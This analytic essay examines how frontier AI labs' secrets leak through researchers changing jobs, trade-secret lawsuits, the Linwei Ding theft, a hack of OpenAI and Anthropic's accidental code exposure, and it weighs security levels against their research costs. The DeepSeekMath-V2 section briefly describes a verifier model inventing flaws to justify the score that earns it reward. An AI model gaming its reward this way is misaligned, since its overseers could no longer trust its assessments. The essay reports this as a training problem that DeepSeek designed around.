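A researcher who changes jobs knows the method behind a model's answers, while a rival that trains on those answers gets only examples of good work. Manufacturers have long had the same problem. For *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms and found that, on average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through departing staff, suppliers, customers, patents and study of the product itself.

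By that standard OpenAI did about as well with GPT-4 as a typical manufacturer, since the detailed leak came 11 months after the main training run ended. But a year is a long time in AI, where RAND puts the shelf life of an algorithmic insight at weeks to years. A chemical firm that learned a rival's process after a year could expect to use it for many more years. Mansfield's figures also leave out part of the catch-up time, because he asked when rivals knew something, not when they had copied it.

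### What a leaver may take

Documents, source code and datasets belong to the employer, and a researcher who copies them to a personal account has probably broken a contract and may have broken the law. Researchers keep their general skills, a principle Apple used to defend itself in a California appeal court in *Hooked Media v. Apple* (2020). According to Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later*, the court reasoned that letting companies sue former employees for using their own knowledge in a new job would in effect impose a non-compete agreement after the fact.

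Specific facts that a researcher remembers are harder to classify. For example, DeepSeek used an unusual setting for R1's reinforcement learning, an ε of 10 where others use about 0.2. Before DeepSeek published it, the number was probably a trade secret, even as a memory. A researcher who left DeepSeek could not lawfully have given it to a new employer. But nobody could have stopped that person from using their general experience with such settings to try high values first, and the new employer might then have found the same number in a few days of experiments.

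Researchers who change employers may also be legally barred from using what they know about failed experiments. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted, counts negative results as possible trade secrets because proof that an expensive approach doesn't work can be valuable to a competitor. In practice, researchers can hardly forget which experiments failed, and a rival that skips an experiment leaves no evidence of it.

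California employers can't avoid these distinctions by forbidding staff to join a competitor for a time, because state law voids non-compete agreements with employees. Since January 2024, the law has also let workers sue over such agreements, covered those signed in other states and required employers to tell staff that the clauses are void. California courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which some other states accept. It lets a company object to a former employee's new job because the person could not do it without using the company's secrets. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* traces the rejection to a 2002 case, *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, in which the court thought the doctrine would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes.

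OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and much of Google's AI staff are in California, where non-competes are generally void, so a researcher can leave one company and start at another right away. English courts enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had six-month non-competes for some London staff and year-long ones for some senior researchers, and paid them during that time.

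The toy model of leakage gives a rough estimate of how much the wait could lengthen a secret's life. A secret in the model lasts four months on average, and would last 18 if job moves were the only way it could end. If every leaver had to wait six months and said nothing in the meantime, no secret could escape through a job move in its first six months, and the average life would rise from 4 months to 4.8. A year's wait would raise it to 5.0 months, and stopping job moves altogether would raise it to 5.1. Six months gets most of the benefit because by then the secret has usually got out some other way.

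Google would gain less than this, because its California staff work on the same Gemini models as its London staff and can join a competitor at once. A non-compete in London protects only knowledge that Google keeps in London. It may also put off recruits, as restrictions on publishing do.

### xAI's suits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has tested what American law can do in place of a non-compete. On 28 August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had accepted a job at OpenAI. In its *Complaint* (2025) it accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, violating California's law on computer data, and fraud. xAI's account was that Li sold about $7 million of company shares and abruptly quit three days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). xAI also claimed that he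 later admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had taken secrets and tried to hide it.

Five days after the suit, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued a temporary restraining order. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. It also barred him from doing any generative AI work for OpenAI or another competitor, or discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that its confidential information had been deleted. This had the effect of a short non-compete, which xAI could not have obtained by contract. But the ban would end once xAI confirmed the deletion, regardless of what Li still remembered.

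The order was temporary and did not decide whether the accusations were true. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), Li's lawyer worried that complying with parts of it could incriminate his client in a possible criminal case. Li later invoked his right to silence when asked whether he had shared xAI's secrets with OpenAI.

xAI then sued OpenAI itself. Eight xAI engineers and executives had left for OpenAI in quick succession in the summer of 2025, and xAI alleged that two of them, including Li, had taken source code and other confidential material. It argued that OpenAI had organised the departures, or at least profited from them, to get its secrets. In its formal answer in October, OpenAI denied improperly encouraging anyone to leave and maintained that it recruits lawfully.

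Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She found that even if the employees had stolen secrets, xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI, their new employer. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026).

xAI's second attempt rested on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI had asked him to present a past project, knowing that he had worked on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model. The slides allegedly covered xAI's training recipes, which of them had worked best, and the problems it had run into. The first page carried the label "confidential material".

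Lin dismissed the case again on 15 June, this time for good, in her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She reasoned that asking candidates about their past work is routine in hiring and doesn't imply a request for secrets. She also found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's engineers should have recognised what they heard as secret. Li might have used the slides only as speaking notes, and listeners might have taken the label to refer to his promise to keep his talks with OpenAI private. She contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company had allegedly received a report marked with the owner's name and "Internal Only".

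Her other reason, which matters more for how ideas spread, was her reading of federal trade secret law. The law covers acquiring, disclosing or using a secret, and Lin read "acquiring" to require active conduct. A company that merely listens while a candidate gives away a former employer's secret has therefore not acquired it. The candidate may still be liable. The company would be too if it used a secret that it knew, or had reason to know, the candidate was wrongly disclosing, but the owner has to prove the use. The law firm Beck Reed Riden calls this the black box problem in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Outsiders have little chance of noticing a borrowed technique when a lab publishes nothing about its training, so secrecy also protects the borrower.

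Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, appears to make a stronger claim than xAI's, though it concerns hardware rather than algorithms. Apple alleges that a former engineer entered its network after leaving and downloaded dozens of files, and that OpenAI's interviewers asked candidates to bring real components to "show and tell". Both allegations describe people actively seeking specific material, which xAI had not managed to allege. These are allegations too, and OpenAI has said it has no interest in other companies' trade secrets.

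xAI's case is still alive on appeal. On 13 July xAI gave notice that it would appeal, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs hours later, as Blumberg describes in *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*. xAI filed its opening brief with the Ninth Circuit appeal court in August, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). On 30 September a judge refused OpenAI's request for costs, because xAI's claims had fallen short but were not "objectively specious", according to Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

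The appeals court may read "acquiring" more broadly. If it doesn't, a lab in California has little protection against a researcher who leaves with secrets only in memory. The lab can sue the researcher, but it can't delay the new job, and it will struggle to sue the new employer.

### How often people move

Lawsuits show only a few of the moves. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles, found in 2025 that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. The ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

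These rates show why the number of people who know a secret matters so much. If n people know it, each leaves at a monthly rate λ, and a fraction s of leavers join a rival, then the average time until the first of them does so is

1 / (n × λ × s) months.

OpenAI's 67% retention over two years corresponds to a monthly departure rate of λ = −ln(0.67)/24, or about 1.7%. If 50 people know a technique and one in five leavers joins a rival (a guess), the first of them reaches a rival after six months on average. At Anthropic's departure rate, it takes about 11 months. If only ten people at OpenAI know the technique, it takes 30 months. Restricting access to a technique can therefore delay a leak more than improving retention does, though it also slows the work of colleagues who could have used it.

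The calculation overstates leaks because it counts every move as one. Some researchers who leave keep their promises of confidentiality, and others join teams that have no use for what they know. SignalFire's ratios also depend on company size, since a large company has more people who could leave for a small one.

### What the hiring companies gained

The founding of Anthropic is the best-known case of researchers taking know-how to a new lab. The company's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Several had co-written the GPT-3 paper, including Tom Brown, its first author, and Jared Kaplan, who had also led the work on scaling laws.

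Anthropic had no earlier models to compare, so the best comparison is with another small company. AI21 Labs, which had GPT-3's published recipe but not its authors, finished training a model of about GPT-3's size in mid-2021. That December, Anthropic described a model with 52 billion parameters, less than a third as many as GPT-3. It had raised $124 million in May, about two and a half times Cottier's estimate of what GPT-3 cost with trial runs, so it may have chosen to stay small. Either way, Anthropic, with GPT-3 authors on staff, did not publicly match GPT-3 sooner than AI21 did with the paper alone.

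Later results better support the idea that people matter. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index about a year after GPT-4's release, before Google or Meta did so with far greater resources. But Anthropic was three years old by then. OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training run about 20 months after Anthropic's founders left, and they could not have taken with them what OpenAI learned in those months.

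Meta's hiring in 2025 is a better test, because Meta had models from before and after it. Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0 on the index in July 2024, well below the 142.7 that OpenAI's o1 reached that December. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and did not write out its reasoning, although DeepSeek had published a recipe for doing so three months earlier. At the end of June, Mark Zuckerberg announced a new group led by Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. His memo named 11 recruits, including seven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Several had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models.

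The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, about nine months later. Meta claimed that its new methods could reach Llama 4's level with less than a tenth of the computation. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold gain is worth

12 × ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 25 months

of ordinary algorithmic progress, and Meta made it in the 12 months between the two models. On the face of it, Meta's methods improved twice as fast as the field's.

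Meta's reported efficiency gain over Llama 4 may have come from useful methods its recruits brought with them. It could also reflect unusual inefficiency in Llama 4, since a company that starts far behind has more to gain from published work, and DeepSeek and Moonshot had published a great deal by then. Meta's gain would be average by Epoch AI's higher estimate of algorithmic progress, 10× a year, though that estimate includes gains from training after the main run. Meta was also reporting on its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

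The third case ran in the opposite direction. In January 2026 Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines, which OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, had launched a year earlier. Zoph had already moved between two large labs, having helped write Google's Switch Transformer paper before he joined OpenAI. But Thinking Machines had not yet released a model of its own, only a service for fine-tuning other developers' models, so the three probably had few frontier methods to bring back. OpenAI must also have largely designed its next few months of releases before they arrived. Their return therefore shows little about the value of insider knowledge, although it does show how easily people move in both directions.

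### How much an insider knows

Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated the insiders' advantage at 2.5 months, based on three kinds of knowledge. He ranks knowledge of safety work first, including how companies train a model's character and fix unwanted behaviour, because outsiders know very little about it. He ranks knowledge of what unreleased models can do second. Algorithms and network designs come last, partly because he thinks open-weight models reveal many of the methods, and partly because he can't think of a published design change since GPT-1 that matters for understanding whether models share their developers' aims.

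Insiders also have limited knowledge because companies restrict information internally. Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Employees don't see rivals' secrets, although Shlegeris often hears good gossip about one company from friends at another.

He names three exceptions, all useful to a competitor. The first is the rule for dividing compute between model size and data, which was worth about five months at GPT-3's scale. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew it before DeepMind published it. The second is the training behind o1. The third is a negative result. He thinks OpenAI knew well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains.

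Job moves may explain the first exception, since Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and had written its scaling laws. But they could also have worked out the rule independently, as DeepMind did. Three groups had it within a short time, so it would have been hard to keep secret for long even if nobody had changed jobs. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew about training models on their own chains of thought. If so, OpenAI misjudged which of its methods were still secret.

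Shlegeris ranks knowledge by its value for safety, so a company can still have reason to sue over the knowledge he ranks last. xAI sued over recipes for reinforcement learning, which it described as an area in which OpenAI was "lagging". That would be surprising, because OpenAI had introduced the approach with o1 less than a year before Li left. Either OpenAI lost its lead quickly or xAI overstated its own. Companies also sue for other reasons, such as discouraging other employees from leaving.

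The other obvious objection is that companies offer large sums to recruit these researchers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that Altman was exaggerating how widely it made such offers. Even a fraction of that sum would be hard to explain if the recruits knew nothing special.

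The size of the compute budgets makes such pay less puzzling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. For a company on that scale, a researcher who makes its computing power 1% more effective is worth about $100 million a quarter. But by the earlier conversion, a 1% gain is worth

12 × ln 1.01 / ln 15 ≈ 0.04 months,

or a little over a day of lead. A lab can sensibly pay an enormous salary for a tiny advantage, so high pay is weak evidence that researchers carry secrets worth months.

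High pay also doesn't show whether an employer is buying secrets or skill. When Meta hired people who had worked on o1, DeepSeek's account of a similar method had been public for five months, and Meta had more chips than DeepSeek. If Meta had needed only the method, it could have used the published account. It was probably paying mostly for people who had already made such training work on a large scale and could diagnose failures faster.

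## Theft, hacking and accidental exposure

Researchers who join a rival can lawfully bring their general skill but not their former employer's documents. Theft can expose those documents and other secrets, even at a company whose staff never leave. Two people with inside experience of frontier labs have argued that such theft is easy and valuable.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, that the labs were already developing the key methods for human-level AI. He expected these methods to give American labs a growing advantage now that companies had stopped publishing. But he thought the labs guarded them little better than an ordinary start-up would, and that stealing them was probably the most likely way for China to stay competitive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that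 some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and said they might be succeeding. He was also asking the American government for help with security.

Amodei did not explain how he arrived at $100 million, and the figure is hard to convert into a lead. Suppose it means the computing power that a secret saves in a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, so an extra $100 million would have raised its effective compute by 23%, which by the earlier conversion is worth

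12 × ln 1.23 / ln 15 ≈ 0.9 months.

At its late 2026 spending rate, the company spends the same $100 million in about eight hours, so a secret, like a star researcher, can be worth a lot of money to a large lab but save it hardly any time. The claim that labs guard their secrets badly is easier to check, because some failures are public.

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

The best-documented theft was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and worked on the systems that link its AI chips. From May 2022 he copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the notes app on his work laptop, turned them into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, puts the total at more than 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed that 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

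According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files described Google's own AI chips, its graphics-processor systems, a custom network card, the software through which the chips communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. The list does not mention model designs or training recipes. Chips fall outside RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight. The cluster software comes closer, because a lab that keeps its chips busy gets more training out of them, but the case is mainly about infrastructure.

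In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Chhabria saw no sign that Ding meant to give the secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that by late 2023 he hoped to make money from that government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

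On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the offence, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The Justice Department is appealing against the acquittal. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's start-up Shanghai Zhisuan, its backer MiraclePlus and three related companies, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

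Nobody has publicly traced any rival's progress to the files. Ding told investors in November 2023 that his company would replicate and upgrade Google's platform, but it then had two full-time employees and one part-timer. Several investors had turned down an earlier version of the project, and one of them wanted far more technical detail before it could judge whether the plan would work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the secrets to anybody or opened the notes after uploading them, although he did download them to his own computer shortly before resigning. An expert witness for the defence found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of Google's system from the 105 documents at issue. The defence paid him, but his view fits what is known about large clusters, which take a lot of experience to run.

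Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August (Atkins 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*) and a "systematic, brazen effort" at sentencing (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Google did not detect the theft for about 19 months. Its monitoring software looked for labels such as a document's author and folder, and Ding's copying removed them. In early December 2023 the security team noticed 66 uploaded files and questioned him by video. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case.

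Google investigated Ding again only because someone outside the company told it about his pitch in Beijing. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January 2024, and the FBI searched his home the day before. He would probably have got away if he had not advertised his access to Google's technology on stage.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people familiar with the incident described it to the New York Times, whose article The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

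OpenAI's executives told staff about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other authorities, because they believed that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. Aschenbrenner then sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and others from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He says the company accused him of leaking other information but that its real motive was political. OpenAI says his security concerns had nothing to do with the dismissal.

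OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training run by the time of the intrusion, so employees may well have been discussing its methods. But there is no public evidence that the hacker passed anything on. Any effect on a rival would also be hard to recognise, because a company that built a network like GPT-4's in 2024 could have got the idea from the SemiAnalysis leak or from Google's papers.

The dates are more informative about how thefts become known. OpenAI's staff knew of the intrusion 15 months before the public, which found out only because two people talked to a newspaper.

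### Source code in the wrong package

Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in a package for customers to install. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found it on 31 March 2026. Companies usually scramble such code before distributing it, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that version 2.1.88 also contained a source map, a debugging file that lets programmers translate the scrambled code back into readable form.

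Anyone could use the map to reconstruct about 512,000 lines of code (TechSpot, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the exposure and called it a packaging problem "caused by human error, not a security breach". It removed the package, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub (*Inside Claude Code*). NDTV's *Anthropic's AI Coding Tool Leaks Its Own Source Code* (2026) reports that the company had made the same kind of mistake in 2025 and fixed it. The second exposure came days after Anthropic had accidentally revealed the existence of its unreleased Mythos model (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026).

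The code runs on the user's computer and manages how the model plans, calls tools and edits files. Programmers call this a harness. The code did not include Claude's weights or training methods, but RAND's definition of an algorithmic insight covers harnesses because they improve what a finished model can do. This was therefore a leak of algorithmic insight, and it was larger by volume than the leaked description of GPT-4.

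The leak's benefit to rivals is unclear. Within hours, every competitor could read the code, including code for unreleased features, which probably lost some of their head start. But customers already had the scrambled version, from which a patient engineer can learn a good deal. The harness also depends on the model behind it, which rivals did not get. Other companies' coding tools kept improving in 2026, as they had before the leak, and nobody has shown that any particular improvement came from Anthropic's code.

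### What an empty record shows

None of the public cases shows a rival catching up because of theft, but undetected theft would leave the same record as no theft. A competent spy would not promote stolen technology at a conference, and a rival that trained a better model with a stolen method would have every reason to present the method as its own.

It is possible to work out roughly how little the record rules out. If each theft has a probability d of becoming public, the chance that n thefts all stay hidden is

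(1 − d)^n.

If one theft in ten becomes public, which is only a guess, five successful thefts of training methods would all stay hidden 59% of the time, and ten would all stay hidden 35% of the time. It would take about 29 thefts for the chance that all stayed hidden to fall below 5%. If spies hide their thefts better than this, the lack of public cases rules out even less.

Theft isn't needed to explain how Meta matched GPT-4 or how DeepSeek matched o1. This is some evidence that rivals don't depend on stolen secrets, but release dates wouldn't reveal a stolen hint that saved either company a few weeks.

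### How well a lab could defend itself

There is no reliable count of thefts, so the best evidence on how vulnerable labs are comes from expert judgement. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts, half of them at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which attacks five classes of attacker could feasibly carry out. Of the 44 attack methods in the final list, 38 also apply to model weights. The other six include former employees, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

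The experts rated the human channels that worried them most as highly feasible for attackers of every class. Even amateurs could use compromised open-source software. Like exposed passwords, it works mainly because defenders make mistakes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also warn about the labs' own AI tools, since a coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might reveal one team's secret to an employee on another team.

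They match each class of attacker with a security level, and each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Attacker's resources | Separation of secrets | Examples of other measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | one person, several days, $1,000 | none | software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | professional hackers looking for easy targets | one person, several weeks, $10,000 | teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | exit procedures for leavers |
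| 3 | crime syndicates and insiders | ten people, several months, $1 million | formal compartments with lists of members | monitoring of staff behaviour, no personal devices |
| 4 | standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | encryption separates compartments | limits on travel, disconnected networks |
| 5 | the top priorities of the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | nobody belongs to two of the top compartments | government-style vetting, on-site living quarters |

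The scheme's main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. This is meant to limit the damage when a defence fails, because a spy in one group learns only what that group knows.

The levels are based on experts' judgements, rather than tests, of whether an attack could work. They don't measure how often anyone tries it, and RAND did not inspect any company's defences. Ding's case suggests that having a recommended measure in place is not enough to prevent theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place insiders at level 3 and recommend software that stops data from leaving the company. Google had such software, and Ding got around it with a notes application.

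The scheme also allows a comparison of a well-known forecast with events. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came with a security forecast by Romeo Dean. The scenario uses RAND's earlier levels for protecting weights. Its fictional leading American lab reaches level 3 by mid-2026, while Chinese intelligence constantly steals algorithmic secrets on a small scale. In February 2027 China steals the weights of the lab's best model.

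The scenario's date for the weight theft has not arrived, and none of the incidents above involved weights. The constant small thefts in the scenario matter most for algorithmic leads, but outsiders can't check whether they are happening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the security measures at levels 1 and 2 and could begin on level 3. That is a little behind the scenario's lab, though they were describing the industry in general and the protection of insights, which is harder than protecting weights. The known exposures also differ from the forecast. An engineer stole files for his own start-up, a hacker who was apparently a private individual read a staff forum, and Anthropic published its own code by mistake.

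### Security that slows the lab down

Protection also hinders research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at level 3, and expect levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works. At level 4, researchers could work remotely only from approved places, and the company would review what they publish and post online. At level 5, they could not work remotely on the protected methods. AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which strict compartments prevent, much as secrecy slowed GCHQ's own work on public-key cryptography.

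A lab with strict rules may also lose recruits. Federal and Californian law prevents OpenAI from rejecting people because of their nationality, and policy researchers told the New York Times that keeping foreign talent out of American projects could significantly slow the country's progress. Experts at RAND's workshop generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense for a particular company.

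The toy model of leakage, in which a secret lasts four months on average, gives a rough idea of when strict security would shorten a lead. If theft is added as another channel that would by itself end a secret after 18 months, the same as job moves, the average life falls to 3.3 months. Perfect protection against theft would bring it back to 4 months and add about 0.19 months, or just under six days, to the lab's average lead.

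Now suppose that the same protection slows the lab's algorithmic progress by a fraction s. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, the lab loses

12 × s × ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 4.9 s months

of lead in a year. A slowdown of 4% cancels the whole benefit. A slowdown of 10% costs about 15 days a year, and the loss grows each year that the rules stay in place, while the benefit does not.

The answer changes if theft is much faster. If a well-placed spy would deliver each secret after a month on average, the secret would last only 0.8 months. Perfect protection would then add about 25 days to the average lead, and the lab could accept a slowdown of nearly 17% in the first year before the slowdown outweighed that gain. The model also overstates the harm from a slowdown, because rivals who rely partly on the leader's ideas would slow down too. Whether level 4 or 5 would lengthen a lead therefore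 depends mainly on how often theft succeeds. Probably no one outside the intelligence agencies knows this, and the agencies may not know either.

The simpler measures don't pose the same dilemma. An automatic check for source maps before each release would have kept Claude Code's source out of the package without slowing research.

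## Models kept from general release

A company that worries about imitation as well as theft can keep a model unreleased, so that rivals have no product to study and no answers to train on. In the toy model of leakage, keeping the product off the market lengthened a secret's life more than stopping employees from changing jobs. Since 2025, companies have announced several models that they did not release, and it is possible to measure how long a rival took to do something similar.

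### The Olympiad model

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which school students write out full proofs. That year, 67 of the 630 contestants won gold, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's experimental model achieved gold at the International Math Olympiad*. A three-person team had started the project a few months earlier, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* OpenAI did not publish its training method. Sam Altman said the company didn't expect to release a model this good at mathematics for several months.

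Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result for a version of its Gemini model in the same month as OpenAI. That was too soon for it to have copied OpenAI, so the two companies must have developed their systems in parallel. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) also reports success by outside researchers, who had a model check and refine its own proofs. An early version of the paper used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google already offered to the public. If the result is sound, customers could already buy much of the ability that OpenAI was withholding, although the outside researchers had the advantage of working after the contest.

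The first open-weight model to reach this level was DeepSeekMath-V2, which solved five of the six problems. DeepSeek released it in November 2025, four months after OpenAI's announcement. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes the model's training. DeepSeek's earlier model R1 had learned from problems whose final answers a program can check. A proof has no such answer, and a model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning. So DeepSeek trained a "verifier" to read a proof, list its flaws and score it 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (badly wrong). The training started from proofs that mathematicians had scored.

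A verifier that earns its reward only for the right score can invent flaws to justify it. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the flaws were real, and used its verdicts in the verifier's training. Then it trained a model to write proofs and assess them itself. Provided that the output had the right format, the reward was

R = 0.76 s + 0.24 m (1 − |s′ − s|),

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gave itself, and m, between 0 and 1, is the quality of its self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets 0, but one that admits the failure gets up to 0.24. With a proof worth 0.5, honesty earns up to 0.62 and overclaiming at most 0.50. The model therefore gains by finding its own mistakes and repairing them before it finishes.

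DeepSeek also used a lot of compute on each hard problem. The model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision, and it could revise for up to 16 rounds.

DeepSeek did this without access to OpenAI's model, its answers (beyond any published proofs) or an account of its method. It had needed just over four months to match o1, which anyone could pay to use, so withholding the Olympiad model added no visible delay. The comparison is rough because DeepSeek's own experts marked the proofs, months after the problems had become public, and Shao and colleagues concede that the hardest Olympiad problems remained difficult for the model. OpenAI had also kept working on its model, and one of its researchers promised a "much better version" within months, according to The Decoder.

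DeepMind gave outsiders some help by publishing, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), the tests its team had used to guide its own Olympiad effort. DeepSeek used the proof-writing tests to compare its model with DeepMind's, and reported a higher score on the easier half and a competitive score on the harder half.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it worried that people would use the model for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step cyberattack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also succeeded in 3 of 10.

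The equal scores do not prove that the models were equally capable, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But GPT-5.5 could clearly do what only Mythos had been able to do a month earlier. OpenAI must have trained most of the model before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the restriction on Mythos could hardly have affected GPT-5.5's development.

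Open-weight developers were further behind. In July AISI put two open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, which makes them comparable to the best models of December 2025 to March 2026. They had therefore probably not matched Mythos three months after it became public.

The restriction may have made more difference to these developers than to OpenAI. MiniMax redirected its copying to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release, which nobody could do with a model that Anthropic didn't sell. But the lag of 4 to 7 months is no longer than DeepSeek's delay in matching models that were on sale, so the figures don't show an effect.

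### OpenAI's mathematics model

In late August 2026, OpenAI began training a model more capable than any it had released, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem*. On 8 September it published what it described as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize, asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids can break down, and OpenAI's proof shows that they can. OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical writing and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, but did not release the model.

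*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. The rumour led the company to set its new model to work on all the open ones. It had a solution to Navier–Stokes on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. By the end, 10,000 agents were working at once, at a cost of millions of dollars.

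The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had worked on related equations for almost a year. OpenAI's researchers later concluded that the pair had not solved the prize problem. So a mistaken report of a rival's success was enough to make OpenAI spend millions of dollars on the same question.

The case also raises the possibility of a leak through a rival's tools. Besides Claude, Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, and had put their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster said he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI's researchers denied using the pair's prompts or proofs. Nobody has shown that a leak occurred, but a lab that uses a competitor's model for secret work has to trust the competitor not to look at that work.

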